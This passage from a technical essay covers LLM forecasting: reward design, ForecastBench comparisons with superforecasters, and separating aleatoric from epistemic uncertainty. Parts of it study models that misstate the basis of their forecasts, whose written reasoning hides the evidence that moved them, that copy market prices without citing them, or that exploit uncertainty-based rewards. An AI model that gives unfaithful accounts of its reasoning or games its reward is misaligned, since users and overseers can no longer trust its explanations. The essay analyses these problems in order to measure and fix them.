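| Event happens | 25% | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 2 |
| Event does not happen | 75% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 2 |

Before the rewards are divided by their standard deviation, the 30% forecast gains 0.15 a quarter of the time and loses 0.05 otherwise, so its gains and losses cancel out on average. After the division, the gain and the loss are the same size. The 20% forecast scores better three times out of four, so training pushes the model towards overconfidence. Ye and colleagues found this effect in practice. The division worsened the trained model's scores but hardly changed the share of questions on which its favoured outcome occurred. They left the division out of AlphaBet, as Chandak and colleagues had done with OpenForecaster.

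### Comparing scoring rules

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, August 2026) compared five proper scoring rules as rewards. All five reward honest forecasts, but they differ in how heavily they penalize different mistakes. If an event happens, having forecast 10% instead of 1% raises the logarithmic score by 2.3, about ten times the gain from having forecast 50% instead of 40%. Under the Brier score, the first gain is only one and a half times the second.

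Turtel and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events and tested it on 965 others. Predicting the overall rate of 28.5% for every test question would have scored 0.204.

| Reward | Where it puts most weight | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | 0.186 | 0.110 |
| Logarithmic | Probabilities near 0% and 100% | 0.165 | 0.043 |
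| Brier | Even across the scale | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| Spherical | Fairly even across the scale | 0.168 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8) | Low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8) | Probabilities near 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 |

All five rewards helped, and most of the differences between them were small. A statistical model of the errors suggested that the Brier reward mainly taught the language model to use information better, while the logarithmic reward did more to reduce random variation in its forecasts. Most rewards were tested in only one training run, so these results alone are not enough to choose between the top two. All five rewards depend only on the final probability and the outcome, which matters more for separating frequencies from judgment than the differences between them.

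### Why a coin and a merger earn the same reward

Suppose a model gives a 50% chance that a fair coin will land heads and a 50% chance that two companies will complete a merger this year. Like any 50% forecast, each earns −0.25 under the Brier reward whatever happens. Under RLCR, the answer "yes, 50%" earns 0.75 if it is right and −0.25 if it is wrong. If both probabilities are correct, the average reward is 0.25 for each question. The extra point used with OpenForesight raises both averages to 0.75.

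The Brier reward for the merger forecast is −0.25 no matter how the model explains the number. The model could truthfully call it a judgment based on news reports, or falsely claim to have counted 200 similar mergers. The training therefore gives the model no reason to describe the coin and the merger differently, or to describe either one truthfully.

Turtel and colleagues prompted their model to "acknowledge the limitation, and widen uncertainty" if information was missing. The reward covered only the second instruction. An overconfident number scored badly, but the model lost nothing by failing to acknowledge the limitation.

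Training may help indirectly. If a model forecasts better after counting real cases, training will reinforce the counting, and the counts may appear in its reasoning. Training on forecasts made on several dates also rewards the model for treating the coin and the merger differently as evidence arrives. Suppose a regulator's ruling will move the merger's probability from 50% to either 10% or 90%. A model that follows the news can expect a penalty of 0.25 before the ruling and 0.09 after it, but no news lowers its expected penalty for the coin. The model may therefore learn that its 50% for the merger, unlike its 50% for the coin, is likely to change, though training still doesn't reward it for telling the user.

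### What forecasting models leave unsaid

Without a special reward for doing so, a model's written reasoning may not reveal the basis of its forecast. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, July 2026) tested how well the reasoning reflects the evidence by removing one news article at a time from the prompts of Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained on OpenForesight. In 460 cases, this moved the forecast by more than five percentage points. In 107 of those (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it normally would between two runs on the same prompt, so a user reading it could not have seen that the article mattered.

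The model was more open about its use of false evidence. When the researchers inserted a misleading article, it adopted the article's claim and cited the article on 81% of questions. The citations are reassuring about the model's honesty, but its acceptance of the claims raises doubts about its judgment.

Sarfati and colleagues had a larger version of the model answer without reasoning first. Its stated confidence was almost the same as with reasoning, and on about two thirds of the questions it gave the answer it usually reached after reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. The model may therefore have settled on the number before writing much of its explanation for the forecast.

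They also trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to predict whether the 8B model's answer would be correct. The probe had a calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. When the model's stated confidence was about 93%, its answers were correct only 70% of the time. But the probe and the stated confidence ranked correct answers above wrong ones equally well, so the probe seems to have corrected the model's overconfidence rather than found additional information about which answers were right.

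Because the probe predicts correctness, it would ideally give 50% for both the coin and the merger. A developer could train a different probe to detect whether a forecast is based on counts or judgment. The test questions would need to cover the same subjects for both kinds of forecast, since otherwise the probe might only be recognizing coins and companies.

### Additions to the reward

Researchers have tried several richer rewards, but none of those described here gives a model credit for stating what a probability is based on. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to insert a marker in its reasoning when it was unsure. A correct answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer earned −2 without the marker and 0 with it. If p is the chance of being right, the marker gives a higher expected reward when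 3.5p > 5p − 2(1 − p), or when p is below about 57%. The coin and the merger, at 50% each, would both get the marker.

Guo and colleagues also sorted wrong answers into "epistemic" errors, made with more than 50% confidence, and "aleatoric" errors, which were all others. These labels depend only on how confident the model was, not on whether its uncertainty came from chance or missing knowledge.

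*SAGE* (Shi, Zhang and Ye, 2026) rewarded a model for stating uncertainty that matched how much its repeated answers varied. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, this reduced the calibration error to 0.031, compared with 0.118 for the best of the other methods. The idea might help with forecasts, because a model asked repeatedly would probably always give the coin 50%, but its figures for the merger might range from 35% to 65%. However, the paper tested only questions with known answers, and a model can also repeat a baseless guess consistently.

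*Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) describes training models to spread probabilities over several possible answers. These probabilities give more detail about what might happen but don't explain why the model chose them, and a reward for probability ranges would have the same limitation. According to Han and colleagues, the company UniPat AI uses a rubric to reward a forecasting agent's process. A rubric could give points for naming the evidence, but a grader that sees only the text would also reward convincing made-up evidence.

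*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) lists among earlier work another approach, which bases the reward on a simulated reader of the model's text. Developers could adapt this approach by having the simulated reader predict how far the forecast will move after the next piece of news. The model would then get a higher reward for an explanation that helps the reader predict that the 50% forecast will be stable for the coin but unstable for the merger.

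The most direct addition would be to train on examples whose basis the developer already knows. Half the prompts could contain a table of past cases and the other half only a description of the situation. The developer would choose the tables so that the same probabilities are reasonable in both halves. The model would state a probability and its basis, and the program would subtract 0.1 from the reward if the stated basis was wrong. A 50% forecast would earn −0.25 if the stated basis was right and −0.35 if it was wrong. Because the deduction does not depend on the probability, the model would still do best by reporting the number it believes.

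The program has to penalize the model both for inventing records and for calling a record-based forecast a judgment. If it penalized only invented records, the model could avoid the penalty by calling every forecast a judgment. *UCPO*, presented at ICML, reports that models exploit existing uncertainty-based rewards in similar ways. The model would also struggle to apply this training in ordinary use, where it often mixes judgment with past cases recalled from its training data.

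## ForecastBench: time-series questions and one-off questions

A reward that depends only on outcomes treats questions answered from counts and questions answered by judgment alike, but evaluators can at least score the two separately. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that roughly does this. Every two weeks, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, releases questions about events that have not happened yet, so the answers cannot have been in any model's training data. Superforecasters have also answered some of the questions.

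### Two ways of making questions

Each round now has 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program writes by filling a template from a regularly updated data series. The series cover subjects such as political violence, economic indicators and share prices. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, gives an example from September 2025 that asks whether the Philippines would have more riots in the 30 days before 27 December than in an average 30-day period over the previous 360 days. A forecaster can compute a base rate by counting how often past 30-day totals exceeded the earlier average. Forecasters answer each dataset question for up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead.

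The other half are market questions from Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, platforms where people bet on events or submit forecasts. One example is "Will a human step foot on Mars by 2030?" Nobody has landed on another planet, so there is no series of past landings to count. The institute averages the scores within each type and gives the two averages equal weight.

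Since March 2026 it has reported them on a scale that Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, call the Brier Index:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100.

Higher is better. Perfect foresight scores 100, and answering 50% every time scores 50.

The two types of question require different evidence. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, ran a forecasting agent on 400 of the benchmark's questions and changed one component at a time. The table shows how each change affected the Brier Index, with an asterisk marking statistically significant effects.

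| Version of the agent | Market questions | Dataset questions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard version (score) | 77.1 | 61.8 |
| With the market price added | +7.1* | +0.2 |
| Without web search | −8.4* | −0.7 |
| Without tools for fetching data | +2.0* | −2.8* |

News and other people's forecasts helped the agent with market questions, and data series helped it with dataset questions. The agent scored much worse on the dataset questions, even though it had better records for them. Even with a long price history, whether a share price rises over a week is close to a coin flip. A well-founded probability can therefore be near 50%, even though a forecast near 0% for a singular event can be almost certainly right.

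Murphy also tried supplying base rates calculated for each data source and type of question. When a model without tools received them, its score on dataset questions fell from 59.8 to 51.9. Murphy attributes the drop to rates that did not fit the particular question. The base rates made almost no difference to the agent, which could look up better data.

### From a human lead to likely parity

In July 2024, 39 superforecasters and 500 members of the public forecast 200 of the questions. Karger and colleagues compared the median forecast of each group with forecasts by language models. These are ordinary Brier scores, so lower is better:

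| Forecaster | Dataset questions | Market questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| Public (median) | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shown current prices and data values | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without them | 0.138 | 0.133 | 0.136 |

The extra information improved Claude's score only on market questions. Karger and colleagues scored unresolved market questions against the crowd's latest forecast, so part of that gain came automatically from agreeing with the crowd.

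Later models answered different questions, so the institute adjusts scores for difficulty. It measures a market question's difficulty by the Brier score of the market price. By October 2025 the best model, GPT-4.5, had an adjusted score of 0.101, against 0.081 for the superforecasters. In early 2026 the gap was 0.017. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds projected in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that models would catch up in June on dataset questions and in August on market questions.

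Both dates turned out slightly late. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. By July, a system from the startup Cassi AI had become the first to rank above them on market questions. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* had put the superforecasters ahead on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8 on the Brier Index.

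The Forecasting Research Institute tested for parity by calculating how surprising the observed scores would be if a system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Equal accuracy therefore cannot be ruled out, but too few questions could give the same result even if accuracy differed. The institute warned that the results could shift as more questions resolve, that its statistical link to the 2024 forecasts grows less reliable with time, and that the overlapping error margins support parity better than an AI lead.

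It planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026, but no results had appeared by early December. In November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) still cited the July comparison as evidence that AI equals or beats top human forecasters on traditional questions.

### The 2024 human forecasts

Within days of the July announcement, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the institute was comparing constantly improving AI systems with a single set of human forecasts from two years earlier. It also argued that the superforecasters had worked largely alone, although teams forecast better. According to Karger and colleagues, however, participants could see and discuss one another's forecasts halfway through the nine-day exercise, and each question received about eight forecasts on average.

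A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* made the opposite complaint, that the institute was comparing a single model with the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than its individual members. This objection applies less to Cassi, whose system combines forecasts from several models.

Metaculus collects fresh human forecasts in regular contests between professional forecasters and AI bots. The professionals led the best bots by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer lead of 0.26 points, too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). Metaculus's forecasters and questions differ from ForecastBench's, but these results make it unlikely that the old human baseline alone explains the apparent parity.

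### Shown the price

The more serious objection is that models can copy the market prices. On the benchmark's main leaderboard, the prompt for each market question includes the platform's price from ten days before the forecasts are due. When GPT-4.5 outscored several newer models on these questions in 2025, Bastani and colleagues found that it was mostly copying those prices. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices, and 26 of 122 matched them exactly.

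*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates the score a forecaster would get by submitting the displayed price unchanged. In August 2026, that forecaster would have scored a Brier Index of 70.9 on market questions, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi. Of 527 forecasters with enough resolved questions, 442 scored reliably worse than the price, and none scored reliably better after correction for the number of tests. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest, and each beat the price in an uncorrected test.

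The institute also runs its own models on the same questions with and without the price. According to Dominus, they typically scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. The lower score is barely better than a model would get by answering 50% every time. Even the models given the price would have scored higher by copying it.

Agents that search for evidence do better. On the questions Murphy used, the agent scored 77.1 without the market price, while the price alone scored 81.5. With the price and a final calibration step, the agent scored 85.2 and was the only system in the comparison that reliably beat the market. However, Murphy ran the agent after the outcomes were known, and an audit found that about 1.5% of later information had got past the filters. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites such leaks as a reason to distrust claims of parity based on past questions.

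As Dominus points out, a forecast close to the market price was not necessarily copied from it, since a good independent forecast would often be close too. The superforecasters also saw prices, and one of them wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right. But other tests also suggest that AI systems rely on markets. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four agents forecast 104 matches. Their probabilities stayed close to the betting odds, and none beat the market. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test on interest-rate decisions in which an AI system did as well as the market and wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers".

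The institute replied to Dominus that systems on the main leaderboard can use tools, so the market price is the right standard for them. That is reasonable if the aim is to find the most accurate forecast by any means. But a user who asks about a possible war that nobody is betting on needs to know how well the model forecasts without a market price. The institute has a separate leaderboard that measures this, but told Dominus that it plans to retire that leaderboard.

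A copied market price also has a different basis from a count or the model's own judgment. If a model takes 65% from Polymarket, its answer should name Polymarket as the source. Otherwise a user who consults the model and then checks the market may think two independent sources agree.

### Differences by subject and framing

An average over all market questions hides large differences between subjects. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gave four models 150 questions from prediction platforms that resolved in 2025, 25 in each of six categories. GPT-5 answered 84% of geopolitical questions correctly, but only 56% of financial ones and 52% of sports ones. Its calibration error was 0.09 for geopolitics and 0.26 for sports. The models did best on a subject full of singular events, perhaps because dramatic political changes seldom happen by a given deadline.

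Including up to ten news extracts in each prompt improved accuracy on some subjects and reduced it on others. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 40% to 68% on finance, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell from 68% to 52% on technology. In one case, a model correctly rated US tariffs on China as unlikely to exceed 150% by the end of June, then changed its answer when given headlines that called an increase likely. Each category had 25 questions, so one answer changes accuracy by four percentage points, and only the larger differences deserve much weight.

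Some of the calibration figures also look wrong. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitical questions correctly, yet its Brier score was 0.40. If a model puts at least 50% on the answer it chooses, a correct answer costs at most 0.25 and a wrong one at most 1, so the score could not exceed

0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34.

The likely cause is that the prompt didn't specify whether the confidence given with each "yes" or "no" referred to that answer or to "yes". The paper's examples include a "no" with a confidence of 0.34 and another with 0.85, which make sense only if the confidence is read differently in each. Asking models directly for the probability that a singular event will happen would avoid this ambiguity when comparing them.

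### Checking forecasts of events that happen once

Evaluators can't rerun 2025 to measure how often riots increase in the Philippines, but they can still check forecasts of such one-off events for calibration. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) defines calibration over all the events to which a forecaster gave the same probability.

Grouping forecasts by their stated probability avoids the reference class problem, because the forecaster's own numbers determine the groups. A landing on Mars and a swimmer's world record can go in the same group if the forecaster gives them the same probability. The alternative would be to find the "true" probability of each event by assembling cases that were identical in every relevant respect. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* expresses doubt that forecasters could agree on such a set even for rainy days.

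Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, proposed a stricter criterion that also requires calibration within parts of an infinite sequence of forecasts. Any two forecasters who meet it must eventually agree. Dawid treats the values they agree on as objective probabilities, but only relative to the information the forecasters took into account.

Human crowds do fairly well on this kind of check. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four platforms. Forecasts generally matched the rate of events in all 12 subject areas, but showed systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. Evaluators therefore need to check subjects separately as well as together. This is harder than it sounds because the usual methods for separating calibration from other parts of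 the Brier score assume repeated forecasts of one class of event, as Merkle and Hartman (2018) explain in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*.

### How many forecasts are enough

Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will rarely see exactly 70 events happen out of 100. If n independent events each have probability p, the standard error of the share that happens is

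√(p(1 − p)/n).

For 100 forecasts at 70%, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/100) = 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points. If the forecasts are calibrated, the share of events that happen will usually lie within two standard errors of 70%, between about 61% and 79%. An evaluator could detect a forecaster whose "70%" events happen half the time, but probably not one whose "70%" events happen 65% of the time.

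For 400 forecasts at 1%, the standard error is √(0.01 × 0.99/400) = 0.005, or 0.5 percentage points, which is half the probability being tested. The evaluator expects four events, and any number from one to eight would be unremarkable. A true rate of 0.5% would produce about two events and a true rate of 2% about eight, so the check could easily miss a true rate half or twice the stated one. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the stated probability takes 43 forecasts at 70% but 9,900 at 1%.

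This matters for ForecastBench because about half of its market questions are priced within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. It matters even more for wars and other disasters, where the difference between a 0.5% and a 2% chance can determine whether precautions are worthwhile.

The formula also assumes that the events are independent. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, show that forecasters who don't learn the outcomes as they go can expect to be well calibrated on a set of interchangeable events only if they regard those events as independent. Suppose the 100 forecasts at 70% come from 20 dataset questions with five dates each, and outcomes for the same question have a correlation of 0.5. The variance is then 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times as large, and the standard error rises from 4.6 points to 7.9. A single surprise, such as a new war, can also decide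 many market questions at once.

Small samples also limit the comparison with superforecasters. Only 57 of their market questions had resolved by August 2026. Dominus estimates that the superforecasters beat the market by 0.017 Brier points, but the 95% interval runs from 0.002 to 0.035.

### A calibrated group and a single forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to 100 events and 70 of them happen. A better-informed rival gives 90% to half of these events, of which 45 happen, and 50% to the other half, of which 25 happen. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but the first gave no event the probability the better information supported. The rival's Brier score is better, at 0.17 against 0.21. Without the rival's forecasts, an evaluator would have had no sign that the first forecaster was missing information.

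For this reason, *The calibration question* (1984) rejects long-run frequencies as a test of the probability of any particular event and treats calibration as a property of a forecaster's whole body of opinion. Höltgen points out that people can learn from calibrated forecasts how many events in a set will happen, but not which ones. An investor with equal stakes in 100 mergers may need only the number, but a user deciding whether to open an office near a disputed border has a stake in one event.

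A good record still gives that user some reason to trust the next forecast, provided the new question resembles the ones in the record. In a simulated world, evaluators could check a single forecast directly. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) built a benchmark on a computer strategy game. They propose replaying the game many times from the same position and scoring forecasts against how often each event occurs. Real events can't be replayed, so the user has to judge how well a record on other questions applies to the new one.

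### Labelling questions by their precedents

ForecastBench's two question types are a poor guide to that judgment because they describe where a question came from, not how many precedents it has. Good Judgment complains of "dataset questions in market clothing", such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A forecaster can start on both of these questions by counting precedents.

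Elections are less clear-cut. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports Brier scores of 0.086 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the market on 16 races, with one race still undecided. Each race happened only once, but forecasters could draw on polls and a long history of earlier Senate races. Sixteen races in a single election are also too few and too closely linked to show much about skill on singular events in general.

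Arranging questions by their closest precedents cuts across the two types:

| Question | Type | Possible reference class | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will expected inflation be higher in a year? | Dataset | Earlier years of the same series | Close |
| Will July 2026 be the warmest July on record? | Market | Recent Julys, allowing for the warming trend | Close |
| Will one party win a particular Senate race? | Market | Earlier races with similar polls | Fairly close |
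| Will fighting between India and Pakistan cause at least 100 military casualties by a given date? | Market | A few earlier crises between the two countries | Loose |
| Will a human set foot on Mars by 2030? | Market | Deadlines for other space missions | Very loose |

A benchmark could add such labels before collecting any forecasts. Several raters would independently name the best reference class for a question, count its cases and calculate the base rate. A question would get the label "close" if the class had at least 30 cases and the raters' base rates were within, say, ten percentage points of each other. It would get "loose" if the classes were small or the rates far apart, and "none" if the raters found no class worth using. These cut-offs are arbitrary, but the raters' disagreement would be useful in itself.

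Evaluators could then publish scores for each label next to the scores of the base rate and the market price. That would help show how quickly AI forecasting skill declines on less traditional questions, which Alexander considers an open question. The data would accumulate slowly. If one market question in ten had no usable precedent, a round would supply only 25 such questions, spread over the whole range of probabilities, and some would take years to resolve.

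The labels would be useful sooner for checking explanations. If a model gave the Mars landing a 3% chance and attributed that number to a long record of similar missions, an evaluator could mark the explanation wrong without waiting until 2030.

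## Repeated outcomes: when the two kinds of uncertainty can be measured apart

If half of the events a model puts at 50% happen, those forecasts are calibrated, but the model may still have lacked information that would have told the events apart. Evaluators can check whether it did if they observe more than one outcome for each case. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with X-ray scans in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*. In their example, a model predicts whether a doctor would say that the bone in a scan needs a cast, and it gives 50% for a large group of scans.

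Every scan in the group might be ambiguous, with doctors evenly split on each. The model's uncertainty is then aleatoric, since no better reading of the scans would remove it. Or half of the scans might clearly show a bone that needs a cast and half clearly show one that doesn't, but the model can't tell which are which. The uncertainty is then epistemic, and a better model could remove all of it.

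### Asking a second doctor

With one label per scan, about half of the labels say "cast" whether the scans are ambiguous or clear. A second label from an independent doctor reveals the difference. Let p be the share of doctors who would say "cast" for a particular scan. Two doctors disagree if one says "cast" and the other doesn't, which can happen in either order, so the probability of disagreement is 2p(1 − p). Over the whole group, the expected rate of disagreement is

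2E[p(1 − p)],

where E stands for the average over the scans. If every scan is ambiguous, p is always 0.5 and the rate is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. If every scan is clear, p is always 0 or 1 and the doctors never disagree. If half of the scans have p = 0.2 and half have p = 0.8, the rate is 2 × 0.16 = 0.32.

A few scans are enough to separate the extremes, because ten pairs of labels on fully ambiguous scans would all agree only about once in a thousand tries. Distinguishing a disagreement rate of 0.5 from one of 0.32 takes more data. With 100 scans, the standard error is about 0.05.

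The rate of disagreement also splits the total uncertainty into two parts. If m is the average of p over the group, then

m(1 − m) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p).

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, which is half the rate of disagreement. The variance of p is the epistemic part.

| Scans in the group | Doctors disagree | Total | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
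|---|---|---|---|---|
| All have p = 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Half have p = 0.2, half have p = 0.8 | 32% | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Half have p = 0, half have p = 1 | 0% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

These numbers are also expected Brier scores. A model that gives 50% to every scan scores 0.25, and a model that knew each scan's p would have an expected score equal to the aleatoric part. The epistemic part is therefore how much the first model could improve by reading the same scans perfectly.

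Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, use the same formula with drawings that people can see as either a vase or two faces. They show that if evaluators add a little random noise to a model's outputs, they can measure how well it reports the two parts, and the error in that measurement is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of doubly labelled cases. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many cases.

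The method requires the doctors to judge independently. A doctor who has seen a colleague's label may simply agree with it, which would make the scans look clearer than they are. The labels also record only the doctors' opinions, which may be wrong. If all the doctors misread the same kind of fracture, they will agree with one another, and a model could predict their labels perfectly and still be wrong about the patient.

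### Higher-order calibration

An answer of "50%" alone doesn't show which row of the table applies. In the framework of Ahdritz and colleagues, the model instead predicts a mixture, a distribution over probabilities such as "half of these scans have p = 0.2 and half have p = 0.8". The model is higher-order calibrated if the true values of p, among all the scans that receive the same mixture, match that mixture. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) points out that ordinary calibration requires only that the average be right, so a model can be wrong about individual inputs as long as its errors cancel out.

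The same split works with other measures of uncertainty. A common one is entropy, which is 0 bits for an outcome that is certain and 1 bit for a fair coin flip. If G is the chosen measure, the total is G(m), the aleatoric part is the average of G(p), and the epistemic part is the difference between them. Choosing G(p) = p(1 − p) gives the formula above.

Anyone can calculate these parts from a mixture, even an inaccurate one. The main theorem shows that if the model is higher-order calibrated, its estimate of aleatoric uncertainty equals the true aleatoric uncertainty, averaged over all inputs that receive the same prediction. Its epistemic uncertainty equals the variation of the true probabilities around their average within that group. The theorem needs no assumptions about how the data arose, but it holds only for the group and not for each input, so a particular scan may be clear even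 if the model's estimate that similar scans are mostly ambiguous is correct.

Nobody observes p directly, so evaluators rely on a limited number of labels per scan. Two labels per scan determine the mean and variance of p, which is enough to fill in the table, but they don't determine the whole mixture. Suppose 64% of the scans have p = 0.5, 18% have p = 0 and 18% have p = 1. Two doctors would disagree on 0.64 × 0.5 = 32% of these scans, the same rate as if half the scans had p = 0.2 and half had p = 0.8. Three labels per scan don't distinguish the two mixtures either. With four labels, all the doctors agree on 44% of the scans in the first mixture and 41% in the second. The gap between what evaluators can verify with k labels per scan and full higher-order calibration shrinks in proportion to 1/√k.

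### Predicting pairs

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) had already developed the version with two labels in *Experts Don't Cheat*. They train a model to predict two independent answers to the same question, letting it see one before it predicts the other. They call looking at the first answer cheating, and their idea is that an expert doesn't need to. The question about two draws from Ellsberg's unknown urn uses the same idea, since the first draw should change the forecast for the second only if the mixture is unknown.

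The amount of cheating gives the epistemic variance for an answer y:

P(first answer is y) × [P(second is y, given that the first is y) − P(first answer is y)].

For the scans with p = 0.2 or 0.8, one "cast" label should raise the probability of another from 50% to 68%. The formula gives 0.5 × (0.68 − 0.5) = 0.09, which matches the table. Johnson and colleagues prove that any model with calibrated predictions for pairs also gives the right variance. Developers can therefore train as usual with a proper scoring rule and change only the data. The variance also limits how far the true probabilities can be from the model's prediction. If the model predicts a 50% chance of heads for a group of coins, with an epistemic variance of at most 0.0005, at least 95% of those coins must have a true probability of heads between 40% and 60%.

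The researchers tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small pictures of things such as trucks and deer, each labelled by more than 50 people. A model predicted what share of people would choose each label. The table compares the epistemic variance that each method reported with its actual squared error. In the harder version, they scrambled the centre of each picture and added extra classes.

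| Method | Reported | Actual | Reported (harder version) | Actual (harder version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair prediction (best version) | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Treating all uncertainty as epistemic | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.682 | 0.161 |

An ensemble is a group of separately trained models, and their disagreement is used to estimate epistemic uncertainty. The eight networks' error nearly tripled on the harder pictures, but their disagreement did not increase. They had learned from the same data and tended to make the same mistakes.

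Johnson and colleagues also trained a small language model to answer requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π" with randomly chosen true statements, for example that the digit is even. A statement can be improbable because it is false or because there are many other true things to say. Rejecting answers on which the model cheated left more answers, with fewer false ones, than filtering by the usual confidence measures. However, some garbled answers received extremely high confidence scores, which a calibrated model would never give. In another test, a model learned to cross a frozen lake from experts who could always see where the ice was unsafe. When the model couldn't see the unsafe patch, the method made it reject shortcuts that might cross the patch.

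Ahdritz and colleagues used more labels per picture. They trained an ordinary model on CIFAR-10, grouped pictures with similar predictions and learned a mixture for each group from half of CIFAR-10H. The average error in the estimated aleatoric uncertainty fell as they added labels:

| Labels per picture | Average error (bits) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.501 |
| 2 | 0.307 |
| 5 | 0.158 |
| 10 | 0.088 |
| 50 | 0.026 |

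Two labels did no better here than an ensemble of eight models, which had an error of 0.308, although pair prediction did much better in Johnson's test. Much of this difference probably arises because Johnson and colleagues measured variance, for which two labels are enough, while this experiment measured the entropy of each picture's labels. If people are evenly split on a picture, its true entropy is 1 bit. Two labels will agree half the time, making the picture look certain, so the average estimate is only 0.5 bits.

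The estimates also helped show where the model needed improvement. Pictures with mostly epistemic uncertainty tended to show objects from odd angles or in close-up, and people could identify them easily. Pictures with mostly aleatoric uncertainty were often blurred or otherwise unclear.

### Events with one outcome

Whether a war breaks out in a given year can be observed only once, so the forecast gets only one label. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for health outcomes, which occur only once per patient, and call it inherent to the task. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance to each of 100 mergers, and 50 of them go through. Each may have depended on chance until the last day, or regulators may have privately decided all 100 before the model made its forecasts. Because the results would look the same in both cases, grouped calibration, as on ForecastBench, can confirm that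 50% was right on average, but it can't show how much of the uncertainty a better-informed forecaster could have removed.

Asking a second expert doesn't solve the problem. Doctors' labels work in the X-ray example because the model's task is to predict what doctors would say. If two experts on mergers agree, that shows only that they hold the same opinion, perhaps because they rely on the same sources.

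In *Can we trust our models?*, Hoarau (2026) proposes a check called epistemic calibration that requires only one outcome per case. It groups forecasts by the whole distribution the model reports, rather than by the average alone. If some 50% forecasts have a narrow spread and others a wide one, both groups must come true half the time. Evaluators could apply this check to singular events, and it would expose a model whose wide-spread 50% forecasts came true only 30% of the time. But it doesn't test whether the spread is the right size. A model that reported a wide spread around 50% for coins known to be fair would pass, because half the coins would still land heads. Hoarau also proves that if a model passes, the spread adds no information about the outcome beyond the average.

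Evaluators can learn a little more by waiting for news. In the earlier merger example, a regulator's ruling moves a 50% forecast to either 10% or 90%. If the later forecasts are calibrated, they can replace p in the formula, which gives 0.25 = 0.09 + 0.16. The ruling removed 0.16 of the uncertainty, so at least that much was epistemic. The remaining 0.09 could be due to chance or facts the ruling didn't reveal.

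Evaluators can get repeated outcomes by replaying a computer game from the same position, as in ForecastBench-Sim. A developer could train a model on pairs of outcomes from such games and then ask it about wars, but could not directly check whether the model still separated the two kinds of uncertainty correctly.

### Larger models in place of the truth

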